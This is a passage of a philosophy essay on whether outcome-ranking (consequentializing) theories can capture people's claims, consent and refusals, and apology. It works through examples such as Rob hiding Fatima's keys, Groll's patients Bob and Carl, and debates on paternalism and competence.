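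Brown doubts that a theory with such rankings is still consequentialist. On his definition, there has to be exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that the right acts are always those that bring about the best world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition just when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which outcomes it is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
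- No moral dilemmas: at least one available option is always right.
- Dominance: if one outcome is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is wrong in every choice that includes the first.

Rob's new ranking is not agent-neutral. One could combine everyone's rankings into a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person, much as all the runners in a race share the goal of winning. But many different rankings of the pairs would guide everyone equally well, because nobody ever has to choose between one world from Rob's position and another from Fatima's. There is therefore no reason to treat one of these rankings rather than another as *the* good. Rob can still follow *V*ᵢ, whether or not it counts as a ranking of the good.

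The other conditions limit what any such ranking can express. A ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one outcome at the top, so at least one of the agent's options must be right. If Rob has promised the last seat in his car to both Fatima and Stephanie, the ranking cannot express the view that he acts wrongly whichever of them he takes. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts this limit in favour of consequentialism.

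His example of a failure of dominance is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80 percent of the best available welfare. When the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. When they are worth 60, 80 and 100, the options worth 80 and 100 are both right. No fixed ranking gives both results, because 100 would have to rank above 80 in the first choice and tie with it in the second. Anyone who thinks that we may do less than our best, as long as we do enough and respect people's claims, faces the same difficulty.

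### How large the penalty should be

In Rob's original calculation, the concert was worth 5 to Fatima, deafness was worth −100, and overruling her did 4 units of harm. If *r* is the chance that she goes deaf, letting her go scores 5 − 100*r* and hiding the keys scores −4 − *L*. He hides them when

$$100r > 9 + L$$

If the danger is to her life, and he values her death at −1,000, the left side becomes 1,000*r*.

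| Penalty *L* | Rob hides the keys to save her hearing if the risk is above | Rob hides the keys to save her life if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 59% | 5.9% |
| 91 | never | 10% |

A finite penalty can therefore be outweighed when enough is at stake. This isn't absurd in itself, since most people think that some claims are outweighed in an emergency. But a large number of trivial benefits can also outweigh the penalty. If 200 neighbours would each gain 0.1 from not hearing Fatima's car at midnight, that adds 20 to the score for hiding the keys. With *L* at 10 and the risk at 10 percent, hiding them now scores 6 against −5, so Rob hides them to keep the street quiet.

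An infinite penalty would prevent this. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, a requirement that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But an infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost anything you do has some chance of breaking a promise you have forgotten. If so, all of Rob's options, including leaving the keys where they are, have an expected value of minus infinity.

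Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but one has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, another a 1 percent chance, and the third a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. The doctor should choose the safest, but if a death has infinite disvalue, all three are equally bad. One solution is to keep two scores, one for deaths and one for lesser harms, and to look at the second only when the first is tied. The doctor then compares the chances of death and picks the safest medicine. But this rule also forbids driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill somebody and relieving any number of headaches can't compensate for that. Exact ties in the first score would be so rare that the second would hardly ever matter.

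A natural response is to ignore tiny risks, say those below one in five million, but this can lead you to ignore everything that could happen. Martin Smith's next example is a pile of ten million pills, of which one is poisonous and the rest are painkillers. The chance of handing your friend the poisonous one is below the threshold, so you may ignore it. But each of the other pills is just as unlikely to be the one you hand over, so if you list the outcomes pill by pill, you will ignore them all. Smith proposes measuring some risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

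Larger thresholds have a different problem, which Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised with the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him, and you aren't sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose that killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, but that you may shoot if the chance of his innocence is below 5 percent. Now suppose there are two skiers, on different slopes above different villages, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

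$$1 - 0.96^2 \approx 7.8\%$$

so it seems that you may not shoot both. Huemer objects that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, doing both should be permissible too.

A defender of the threshold could reply that each skier has a claim only about the shot aimed at him. Neither faces more than a 4 percent chance of wrongful death, and nobody has a claim about the pair of shots. This reply is promising, but it requires keeping track of who has a claim to what, and an agent that adds up its expected violations loses that information.

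### Whose claim it is

If someone found a ranking that lacked these defects and always led Rob to do what Fatima's claims require, it would be enough for some purposes. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory just so he can use decision theory when information is imperfect.

But the penalty attaches to something Rob does, and the same penalty could equally represent the preferences of a man who thinks touching other people's keys is beneath him. Betzler (2009), in *Zweitpersonale Gründe*, raises this difficulty about agent-relative reasons in general. A requirement that an agent not do anything bad himself gives the person affected no obvious basis for insisting that he comply. Betzler isn't satisfied with Darwall's solution either, and thinks that on one reading it ultimately rests on a value, the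 dignity of persons.

Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard make the related objection that an agent with such a ranking refrains from killing out of a self-indulgent wish not to be a killer. Consequentializers can answer that Rob ought to prefer not to override Fatima *because* she is owed respect. His preference would then be based on what she is owed, even though it is about his own conduct. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that Fatima is owed something before any outcomes are ranked.

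Rob can easily include her power to waive the claim in his ranking. He can apply the penalty only when he hides the keys without her consent, so it no longer applies if she says "fine, hide them." But a ranking could just as well make the penalty depend on her father's consent, or on the weather. To explain why it should depend on her consent, Rob has to say that the claim is hers.

The ranking also gives the claim holder no particular standing to complain. Darwall imagines parents who urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. They have taken full account of how much running her own life matters to her well-being, and have concluded that she would still be better off eating it. He thinks they are wrong to deliberate about this at all, even if their conclusion is correct. If they add a penalty for overruling her to their ranking and then leave her alone, they will still have treated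 her diet as theirs to decide. She could complain about that however large they made the penalty.

### Managing refusals

Penalties can also make an agent's conduct worse. Suppose that the penalty *L* is 10 and applies only if Rob hides the keys after Fatima has refused. The risk of deafness is 10 percent, so letting her go scores −5. Hiding the keys against her will scores −4 before any penalty. If she agrees to his hiding them, he has not overruled her and the score is 0. Rob thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she will refuse if he asks.

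Without the penalty, he would ask her, and hide the keys even if she said no:

$$0.9(-4) + 0.1(0) = -3.6$$

With the penalty, he would have to accept her refusal, so asking is worth

$$0.9(-5) + 0.1(0) = -4.5$$

If he hides the keys before the subject comes up, he scores −4. The penalty was supposed to make him respect her refusal, but he now makes sure she has no chance to refuse.

The obvious repair is to penalize hiding the keys without consent, whether or not she has refused. Hiding them without asking then scores −14, so he asks. But a "yes" is worth 5 more to him than a "no", so he has a reason to try to get one. If asking when she is exhausted raises the chance of a "yes" from 10 to 70 percent, the value of asking rises from −4.5 to −1.5, and he will do it unless it makes the outcome worse by more than 3 in other ways. Some ways of raising the chance are proper, such as reminding her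 what the doctors said. The calculation doesn't distinguish these from nagging her, frightening her or telling her that the concert is off.

Rob could count only free and informed consent, and add penalties for lying and bullying. Each addition rules out a tactic, but he would still look for the most effective one not yet on the list. For example, he might get her to agree in January, when she has no tickets, that he can always look after her keys. To rule out all such tactics in advance, he would need a general account of which kinds of influence leave the decision with her, which is much of what an account of her claim would have to supply.

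Another approach is to remove the motive instead of the tactics. Rob could add 5 to his score whenever she refuses and he leaves the keys alone, so that a "yes" and a "no" are both worth 0. He then gains nothing by influencing her answer. But he also loses his reason to tell her about the risk, if his only reason was to get a better result tonight. And if a mutual friend texts him "she says no" without having asked her, he has no reason to check, whereas someone who recognized her claim would want to know what she had decided. Further terms could restore these reasons one at a time, but they might also restore some of the motive to steer her.

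Once somebody has thought of a particular incentive to manage refusals, a refined ranking can therefore remove it. A ranking could even remove all such incentives, within Brown's limits, by placing every outcome in which Rob respects Fatima's claims above every alternative in which he doesn't. In a simple example of this method from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer keeps the Ten Commandments because God wills it, and his consequentialist counterpart keeps them because outcomes in which he breaks one rank lower. They behave identically, although only the believer is acting out of obedience to God.

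Whoever wrote Rob's ranking would already have to know what Fatima's claims are, including which ways of asking are fair and whose answer counts. Rob could use the finished ranking without knowing any of this. If Fatima asked why he had left her keys alone, he could truthfully say that the alternative ranked lower, but not that he had left them because the decision was hers.

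## Whether a refusal can settle the question

A doctor may leave a patient alone because she ranks operating lower or because the decision is his. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that the patient has good reason to care which it is, even though he avoids the operation either way. Groll's argument starts from two men who need the same operation and both refuse it.

### Bob and Carl

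Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. His doctor explains that the operation has minimal risks and substantial benefits. Bob understands her, but he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk and would rather do nothing.

Carl needs a tube too. He is somewhat confused about where he is and why, doesn't adequately understand the risks and benefits, and believes wild conspiracy theories about his doctor. He does understand that getting the tube means having surgery, and he is adamant that he doesn't want it. Nobody has ever considered Carl competent to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions, and a surrogate has to decide for him.

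Suppose neither man gets the tube. Carl's surrogate has found that Carl's wish outweighs everything else combined. If asked why there was no operation, Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate can both answer that the patient needs the tube but insists he doesn't want it, though Groll thinks they mean different things by this.

Bob is in effect giving an order that only he is authorized to give. The doctor can't dismiss it on the ground that obeying will be bad for him, because the order requires her to leave his good out of her deliberation. Groll calls a will with this role structurally decisive, and he credits Raz's exclusionary reasons and Darwall's second-personal reasons as sources for the idea. Carl can't give such an order. His wish matters only as part of what is good for him, and when it outweighs the other parts, Groll calls it substantially decisive.

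Carl's wish can still matter a lot. Forcing an operation on a terrified man may do him more harm than the illness would, especially if the treatment needs his cooperation for months afterwards, as dialysis does. Groll also thinks that shaping one's own life can be good in itself for someone who lacks medical competence. At ethics case conferences he used to hear some clinicians say that an incompetent patient's wishes count for nothing, and others that respecting them was still centrally important. He thinks each side was partly right, because such wishes may be decisive as part of the patient's good even though they have no weight as demands.

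### Overruling someone by agreeing with him

In another version of the story, Bob's doctor treats him as the surrogate treats Carl. She considers his wish as one part of his good, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob is upset and replies that it was not her decision. Groll concludes that one can disrespect a person's will even while doing what he wants because he wants it.

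Most definitions of paternalism require the paternalist to act against the other person's will. Groll describes a case that challenges this requirement. Ernest would love his friend Sabina to pay off his debt, but hasn't got around to asking. She pays it off for his own good. Although this is what he wanted, her attitude is paternalistic because she gave no thought to his wishes.

In Darwall's example of the daughter and the broccoli, the daughter's will starts out like Carl's and becomes like Bob's. When she is very young, her parents can properly treat her protests as information about her welfare, such as how unpleasant she will find the broccoli and how insisting will affect her in the long run. When she comes home in middle age, they have to treat her will as governing. Running her own life also matters more to her well-being by then, but for Darwall the main change is that she has gained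 an authority she lacked as a small child.

Darwall suspects that a similar confusion lies behind the move in economics and utilitarian theory from measuring pleasure to satisfying preferences. People were attracted by the idea that everyone has a claim to something like a vote in matters that concern them, and they expressed it as a theory of well-being. This conjecture would explain why so many people find it natural to respect preferences that do their owners no good.

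According to Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, which Groll quotes in his later paper, A treats B paternalistically if A aims to affect B or something within B's legitimate control, and substitutes her own judgment or agency for B's because she regards hers as in some respect superior. A's motive doesn't have to be benevolent. An outcome-optimizer comes close to meeting this definition even when it gives way to Bob, because it uses his opinion as one input to its own and so has to regard the judgment it ends up with as at least as good as his.

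Groll isn't sure that Bob's authority fully explains what goes wrong. He imagines two company owners, Eleanor and Zella. Eleanor asks her employees whether to ban trans fats from the cafeteria. They unanimously say no, for no particularly good reason, but she imposes the ban anyway for their own good. Zella's employees petition her for a ban, and she agrees because she thinks it would be good for them. Neither owner treats the employees' will as structurally decisive, but only Eleanor seems to do anything wrong. Groll suggests that the wrong lies in her belief that competent people are failing to use good judgment and need hers as a check.

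This suggestion is more charitable to the outcome-optimizer than an appeal to authority would be. If the optimizer gives way because it thinks highly of Bob's judgment, it is more like Zella than Eleanor. But it will no longer be like Zella once it has evidence that Bob is wrong.

### The refusal as evidence

Suppose that an operation will either do Bob 10 units of good or, if it goes badly, 20 units of harm. If *p* is the chance that it helps, operating is worth

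$$10p - 20(1 - p) = 30p - 20$$

Suppose also that honoring a refusal is worth 3, because it is good for Bob to determine what happens to him. An outcome-optimizer starts with *p* at 0.9, so operating is worth 7. If Bob's refusal affected only the value of leaving him alone, the optimizer would compare 7 with 3 and operate. But Bob may know something about his own body or how he would cope afterwards, so the optimizer takes his refusal as evidence and lowers *p* to 0.7. Operating is now worth 1, which is less than 3, so the optimizer defers.

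The next day a new scan puts *p* back at 0.9. Operating is worth 7 again, so the optimizer operates. Bob has not withdrawn or weakened his refusal, and he may not know about the scan.

For *p* to fall from 0.9 to 0.7, the optimizer must think Bob nearly four times as likely to refuse an operation that would harm him as one that would help. Perhaps he would refuse 77 percent of harmful operations and 20 percent of helpful ones:

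$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.20}{0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.77} \approx 0.7$$

If Bob is known to refuse every operation on principle, his "no" carries no information about this one. Then *p* stays at 0.9, and the optimizer operates without waiting for the scan. The most settled refusals are therefore the weakest evidence about the operation. The optimizer can still give Bob's refusal some weight, because a man with such firm principles will probably suffer more if overruled. If honoring his refusal is worth 8, the optimizer will leave him alone at 0.9 but operate if the scan raises *p* to 0.95, because operating is then worth 8.5.

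A doctor who treats Bob's will as structurally decisive can still show him the scan and tell him she thinks he is making a mistake, and he may change his mind. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, holds that an account of paternalism ought to explain why reasoning with people isn't paternalistic. This is easy to explain if the wrong of paternalism is replacing their judgment. The optimizer might also show Bob the scan, since a willing patient is better than an unwilling one, but it would operate whether or not the scan persuaded him.

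### What consent changes

Consent raises the same problem from the other direction. Suppose Bob's wife says that he wants the operation and is 99 percent certain to agree to it. For the optimizer, asking him could make a difference only in the remaining 1 percent of cases, where he would refuse and it would do better to honor the refusal, worth 3, than to operate for 1. Asking is therefore worth

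$$0.01 \times (3 - 1) = 0.02$$

If Bob is already under anaesthetic for something else, and waking him to ask would reduce value by more than 0.02, the agent will operate while he sleeps. It would have to count his annoyance at not being asked only if he is likely to find out, or if it thinks being asked is good for him whether or not he finds out.

If consent is a permission, the wife's report can't replace it, however reliable she is. Bob has a claim against being cut open, and only he can waive it. Until he does, the doctor has excellent evidence that he will permit the operation but doesn't yet have his permission. What Bob prefers can also differ from what he permits. He might dread the operation but agree to it, or want it but refuse because of a promise to his wife.

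The two views also differ when a patient withdraws consent. Suppose Bob says yes, which raises *p* to 0.95, and then says no in the corridor outside the operating theatre. The staff know that many patients say this out of nerves, so the optimizer lowers *p* only to 0.93. Operating is still worth 7.9, so it proceeds. On the other view, his "no" ends the permission, whatever caused the refusal, unless he is so frightened that he can no longer decide.

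Philosophers disagree about whether consent is purely mental, also requires behavior that signifies the mental act, or is a performance like promising. *Permissive consent* rejects all three views, and argues that the deepest problem for the purely mental view is that consent changes other people's reasons in a distinctively "robust" way. The optimizer needn't take sides, because it treats both a wish that Bob never expresses and a signature on a form only as evidence, though the signature will usually be better evidence.

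Permission to do something doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Groll notes that Bob may have a right to refuse surgery but no right to demand it, since the doctor may have reasons not to operate that have nothing to do with Bob.

### The case for overriding Bob

Groll leaves open the hard question of why it should be wrong to step in when someone is really going to choose badly and the people around him are justified in believing so. He says that an answer would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. An outcome-optimizer can reasonably say that until somebody supplies one, it sees no reason to let Bob come to harm.

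The optimizer's best reason for restraint comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If so, a person's refusal is very good evidence about what is good for him, and an agent that cares only about results will seldom override it. In the calculation above, Bob's refusal stops the operation if it lowers *p* below about 0.77. Mill's argument is strong on how Bob would feel about living with a tube but much weaker on what the scan means.

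Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, accepts that this is the right kind of question but thinks the evidence goes against Mill. Psychologists and behavioral economists have found that people make systematic errors in reasoning, which education does little to correct. Her main example is a man about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. She thinks that many ordinary choices, such as smoking and running up debts, are essentially like this, and that the government should make some of them illegal. Other philosophers have tried to limit paternalism to people who are incompetent, uninformed or not acting voluntarily, but Conly argues that these are all matters of degree. She thinks interference should depend only on whether it does more good than harm.

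Conly's argument gives less support to operating on Bob than one might expect. She defends paternalistic laws, not interference by individuals. *Against autonomy* (2014), a review of her book, explains that she defends paternalism only about means, to help people achieve their own goals. If Bob wants above all to live and has misjudged the risk, he is making an error about means. But if he cares less than his doctor does about living on with a feeding tube, the doctor can't appeal to Conly's argument to correct him.

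The man with the anti-freeze isn't obviously refusing anything, either. Mill said we may seize someone about to walk onto a damaged bridge, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. Anti-paternalists usually accept such interference, which they call soft paternalism, and object only to interfering with a competent adult who knows what he is doing. But Conly's man has heard the facts and rejected them, and so have many patients. Bob's case is clearer than most because he accepts what his doctor says and disagrees with her only about whether the operation is worth it.

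Jason Hanna goes further, according to Cohen's *In Our Best Interest*, a review of Hanna's book of that name. Hanna holds that advancing a person's interests always counts in favor of an intervention, and that intervening is permissible if it is best for that person, all things considered, and wrongs nobody else. He thinks most objections to paternalism are really objections to doing it badly. He answers the complaint that paternalism insults people's judgment by arguing that laws against injustice also assume that people will sometimes decide badly. He also attacks the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Joel Feinberg would not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but would allow a law requiring them to take a safety course before deciding. Hanna asks why motorcyclists who are free to skip the helmet shouldn't also be free to skip the course.

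Cohen finds all this compelling if what matters is that people comply with the best reasons. But he replies that some people want the discretion to make their own mistakes, such as smokers who would rather be free to smoke and suffer for it. Hanna could accept that and count the preference as one of the smokers' interests, which might be outweighed. But Cohen also imagines an anti-paternalist who holds that gains to her welfare are excluded from the reasons that others may act on without her consent. This is Groll's structural decisiveness again, and Hanna can't accommodate it by weighing her interests differently, so he has to reject it. According to Cohen, he sets a closely related view aside near the beginning of the book.

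A more sympathetic paternalist would appeal to Bob's own values. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, describes Mr. R., a competent man who asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator a few days after a riding accident has paralyzed him. Two years earlier he had told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the trauma has distorted his judgment and his doctors should refuse. Ben-Moshe contrasts her with a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken, and argues that the intern's kind of paternalism is easier to justify, particularly if Mr. R. could come to agree with her after thinking it over.

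That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask Mr. R. to wait. But he told his wife what he preferred, and he gave nobody the authority to act on that against his later wishes. If the intern gets her way, someone else will have decided which of his statements expressed his true self.

### Telling Bob from Carl

If a competent patient's refusal settles the matter, anyone who wants to override it has a motive to find the patient incompetent. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, remarks that people often interfere because they suspect that someone making a decision they find so foolish can't be competent.

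The hunch is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients lack the capacity to decide and 30 of those refuse a certain treatment, while only 38 of the other 950 do. Then 30 of the 68 refusals, or 44 percent, come from patients who lack capacity, compared with 5 percent of patients overall. A refusal is therefore a sensible reason to check a patient's capacity. But if the doctors treat every refusal as proof of incapacity, they will override 38 patients who, like Bob, have the capacity to decide. Groll points out that a defective will can't simply be one that makes poor choices, because then nothing would distinguish Bob from Carl.

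Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the standard of competence should rise with the expected harm of the patient's choice. This makes the value of outcomes relevant again, since a refusal settles the matter only if the patient passes a test that gets harder as the refusal becomes more dangerous. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, object that risk isn't the same as difficulty. A juggler who can manage three balls but not four will drop the fourth however dangerous the balls are. They describe a woman with a mild cognitive impairment who understands that an appendectomy will save her life but can't follow the small long-term risks of an extra X-ray. A standard based on risk could find her competent to decide about the X-ray but not the operation. Its defenders can say that she is competent to agree to the operation but not to refuse it. Bromwich and Millum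 reply that it is then hard to see in what sense she can make the decision.

They propose that competence consists of two rights with different foundations. One is the power to waive a claim by consenting, which requires only the capacity to value things, that is, to steadily regard them as worthwhile and as giving one reasons. The other is a claim against paternalistic interference, which requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for one's decisions. Their example is Medhi, who has moderate dementia and has given blood for years. He can still consent to giving blood, although he can't remember how it differs from giving plasma. He can also consent to joining an early trial of a cancer drug. But his carers may step in for his own good, because he is convinced that the drug will cure him when the trial is only meant to find out what it does to the body.

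If this is right, some people fall between Bob and Carl. Medhi's "yes" to the nurse gives her a permission she didn't have before, and no amount of evidence about his preferences could have given it to her. But if he refused a life-saving drug, his refusal might not settle the matter.

### How the earlier accounts treat Bob

Darwall has the most direct account of Bob's refusal. On his view, it is a valid demand, and the scan has no bearing on whether the doctor must comply, although she may tell Bob about it. The drawback is that Darwall can't offer Hanna any reason of the kind she recognizes.

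A doctor who has adopted a policy of honoring refusals, like the director of the clinic, will also ignore the scan. The usual defense of her policy is that people do better overall if others never interfere with their decisions. Bromwich and Millum doubt this, because there seem to be too many cases in which someone clearly chooses badly, even after we count the value of letting him choose.

In the same paper, Bromwich and Millum derive the power to consent from the good of directing one's own life, much as Raz derives normative powers from the value of having them. But they deny that this good can also ground a claim against paternalism, because a careful paternalist has already counted it. In Bob's case, this good has a value of 3, which the 7 on the other side still outweighs. Raz replies that the value supports the power and not each use of it, but this helps only a doctor who already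 respects the power.

Bromwich and Millum base the claim against paternalism on responsibility instead. Someone who can be responsible for his actions can also take responsibility for harm to himself, and others should then normally disregard that harm when deciding how to act. They admit that responsibility isn't always enough, since a lifeguard should rescue a struggling swimmer who knew the risks. It is enough when the swimmer knowingly and voluntarily refuses help. This is plausible, but much of the reason not to rescue him seems to come from his refusal rather than his responsibility. Accepting the consequences of a choice can remove other people's reason to prevent them only if the choice is one's own to make, which a paternalist disputes.

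An agent that includes claims in its ranking can get Bob's case right by leaving his good out of the ranking once he has competently refused. The 10 and the −20 are then removed, honoring the refusal is worth 3, and the scan changes nothing. But if the rule applies only after a refusal, the agent has the same motive as Rob to act before anyone refuses.

### Refusals at any cost

Mill wrote that a person's independence in matters that concern only himself is "of right, absolute". Few of the philosophers discussed here would go that far. Groll says overriding Bob is wrong, other things being equal. Bromwich and Millum think the right against paternalism has a threshold, so that a minor interference with a competent adult may be permissible if it prevents a particularly grave harm. They cite Jonathan Parry for a more radical view. Cholbi says it would be remarkable if even an enormous benefit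 could never justify paternalism.

Still, Bob will die without the tube, and almost everyone agrees that his doctor must not operate. An agent that weighs his refusal against his good can reach this verdict only if honoring the refusal is worth more than his life. If it gives every refusal that much weight, it must also stand by while Conly's man, who has refused to let anyone take the bottle, drinks the anti-freeze. Cholbi answers that the size of the benefit is only one consideration, because some interferences intrude further into a person's agency than others. A friend who wants you to be thrifty might insist that you not buy her birthday presents, or she might secretly disable the advertisements on your computer. The second is worse even if it saves you no more money. Similarly, cutting Bob open after he has thought about it and said no is much more intrusive than grabbing someone's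 arm.

Even if refusals have thresholds, excluding Bob's good is different from giving his refusal a very large weight, because the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose an optimizer values honoring the refusal at 100, while a doctor ignores Bob's good unless overriding him would gain him more than 100. Operating would gain 95 for Bob and, because he would leave hospital sooner, 6 for the ward. The optimizer adds these together, gets 101, and operates. The doctor ignores the 95 and does not operate, since nobody would think a gain of 6 to the ward is a good enough reason to cut open a man who has refused.

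If the gain to Bob were 150, both would operate. The optimizer would have found that operating was worth more than leaving him alone. The doctor would have made a decision that she knew was Bob's to make, and she would owe him an explanation when he woke up.

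## Apology, blame and being held to account

Bob will wake up with a feeding tube that he refused, whoever operated on him, and he may want an apology as well as an explanation. Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, lists what philosophers usually expect of a full apology. The wrongdoer speaks to the person he wronged, admits that he did wrong and was at fault, commits to not doing it again, shows remorse, offers to make amends and behaves with some humility, all in proportion to the wrong. An outcome-optimizer will find some of this easy.

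### What an outcome-optimizer can say to Bob

The agent knows that it operated on Bob after he had said no, and it will admit this to him unless doing so would do more harm than good. It can also sincerely offer repair, since Bob's pain is bad and relieving it is good. But suppose it has money that would do 5 units of good if spent on Bob and 8 if spent on a patient in the next room. It will spend the money on the other patient. If it owed Bob the money, giving it to someone else wouldn't settle the debt.

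Admitting that it wronged Bob is harder. The optimizer can keep track of who has authority over what, so it might believe that it wronged him and could say "I wronged you" without lying. Helmreich's *The Apologetic Stance* (2015) gives an example that suggests this isn't enough for an apology. Jack has given away Jill's secret, and she corners him and questions him. He admits that he told it, that he meant to, and that it was wrong. He also says that he regrets it because it was wrong and that he won't do it again. All his answers are true, but he still hasn't apologized.

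Helmreich doesn't think the missing element is a promise to reform, since people apologize to dying friends they will have no further chance to wrong. Nor does Jack need to be overcome with feeling. Someone who waits outside an office to apologize should go ahead even if he notices no pang of regret when the door opens. On Helmreich's view, an apology is a way of treating the victim. The wrongdoer accepts that he owes her more than he can repay, acts toward her accordingly and for that reason, and gives her the right to hold him to it. Jill can then object, "I thought you apologized," if Jack later boasts about what he did.

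An agent without human emotions might therefore be able to apologize. The outcome-optimizer's difficulty lies in its reasons, since it will treat Bob as someone it owes only for as long as this does some good. It also can't accept his standing to complain, though it can listen to him when listening helps. If he forgives it, he has calmed down, which is a good outcome, but he hasn't released it from any reason it was acting on.

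Compensation can't make up for this. In another of Helmreich's examples, Albie takes Annie's book without asking, she has to buy another copy, and he reimburses her. But he would do the same if he thought it acceptable to take people's books and pay for them afterwards. To avoid treating her that way, he has to offer the money as less than he owes and ask her to accept it anyway, like a debtor who can't pay in full. An agent that has written claims into its ranking will find this hard to do, because it treats the penalty *L* as something a large enough benefit can outweigh. If Rob hides Fatima's keys because the benefit exceeds *L*, he has already taken the wrong to her into account, and he regards the matter as closed.

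A consequentialist may prefer a simpler account, on which an apology reassures the victim by giving her evidence that the wrongdoer has changed. An outcome-optimizer could supply such evidence. Bennett objects with the case of a woman whose friend once wronged her. She knows that he is sorry and has changed, and she trusts him again, but he has never apologized and something feels unfinished to her. This is persuasive, though the woman also asks why he won't just say he is sorry, which suggests that she isn't fully reassured. Bennett's other objection seems stronger. If the standard elements of an apology were only a shorthand for signaling remorse, using them would show only a willingness to signal it, and an outcome-optimizer has that willingness whenever signaling is useful.

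### Being sorry for the best option

Suppose the optimizer operated because the scan put the chance of success at 0.9, which made operating worth 7 and honoring Bob's refusal worth 3. The operation went badly and left him 20 units worse off. The optimizer is sorry in the sense that it would have preferred the other outcome, but it has no reason to regret its decision. About one such operation in ten goes badly, and the optimizer would operate again on the same evidence.

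If the operation went well, the optimizer has even less to be sorry for. Bob is 10 units better off, and he lost only the 3 units that deciding for himself was worth, which the optimizer traded for a larger gain. He could still be furious, and most people would understand why.

The optimizer can regret mistakes. It may have operated after reading another patient's scan, when Bob's own scan showed a 0.6 chance of success and operating was therefore worth −2. It can sincerely admit the mix-up and commit to checking the name next time. But it would have the same regret about a mix-up that led it to leave Bob alone when operating was best, so it would then be sorry for having respected his refusal.

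According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nick Smith thinks a proper apology requires, among other things, recognizing the victim as a moral interlocutor and "categorical regret", which means recognizing that one's act was a moral failure. The optimizer's regret is more like an official expression of sorrow. *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Bennett 2026) mentions critics who complain that European governments have offered only "statements of regret", which stop short of acknowledging responsibility for wrongdoing. The optimizer is more candid than those governments, because it admits that it caused the harm on purpose or knowingly took the risk, but it doesn't think it should have acted differently.

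The agent may add that it never meant to slight Bob, since it counted his good as fully as anybody's. Some philosophers, including Jeffrie Murphy and Pamela Hieronymi, hold that wrongdoing insults the victim's worth and that an apology retracts the insult. In *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology*, Roadevin (2017) reports Adrienne Martin's objection that an act sends an insulting message only if the wrongdoer intends it or tacitly believes it, so in many cases there would be nothing to retract. Roadevin agrees that this form of the view covers too few wrongs, but thinks an act can be disrespectful whatever message anyone sends or receives. If I try to shoot a man and something blocks my line of sight, I owe him an apology even if he never finds out.

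Helmreich makes a similar point about a man who arrives half an hour late and protests that he considers his friend's time more important than his own. The friend was complaining about how the man had acted, not about how he valued the friend's time. Bob can likewise accept that the optimizer gave his welfare full weight and still complain that it took the decision away from him.

The doctor who overrides Bob only to gain him 150 also has trouble apologizing. She would do it again, so she can't promise not to, and to apologize in Helmreich's sense she would have to treat the wrong as unacceptable whatever the benefit. Anyone who thinks claims have thresholds has to explain how she could sincerely apologize in this sense. Perhaps she can use Owens's distinction between wronging someone and acting unreasonably. She would then think that she was right to operate but still wronged Bob, and leave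 it to him whether to forgive her.

Bob might keep her as his doctor without forgiving her. Martin (2010) argues in *Owning up and lowering down* that some apologies give the victim a reason to maintain the relationship but no reason to forgive. Bob might also keep the optimizer if it is a good surgeon, but he would then be relying on a forecast of its behavior. Fabre argues in *The Duty to Accept Apologies* that victims have a duty to accept apologies, and that accepting one involves believing that it has the right verdictive, commissive and expressive dimensions (roughly, a judgment, a commitment and a feeling). Bob could hardly believe this of the optimizer's apology once he knew how it made decisions.

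### Resentment and the objective attitude

Bob's anger is an example of what P. F. Strawson called a reactive attitude. *Freedom and Resentment* starts from how much people care about other people's attitudes toward them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, which we take toward people we are involved with. We can also take an objective attitude, and see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. It leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson says that although you can negotiate with someone you see wholly objectively, you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

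He accordingly divides excuses into two kinds. "He didn't know" and "it was the only way" make us stop resenting a particular injury without changing our view of the person, because they show that he had the regard for us that we demand. "He's only a child" gives us reason to suspend resentment toward him altogether. The optimizer's plea that operating was for the best sounds like an excuse of the first kind, but it shows only that the optimizer cared about Bob's welfare, and Bob was demanding a different sort of regard.

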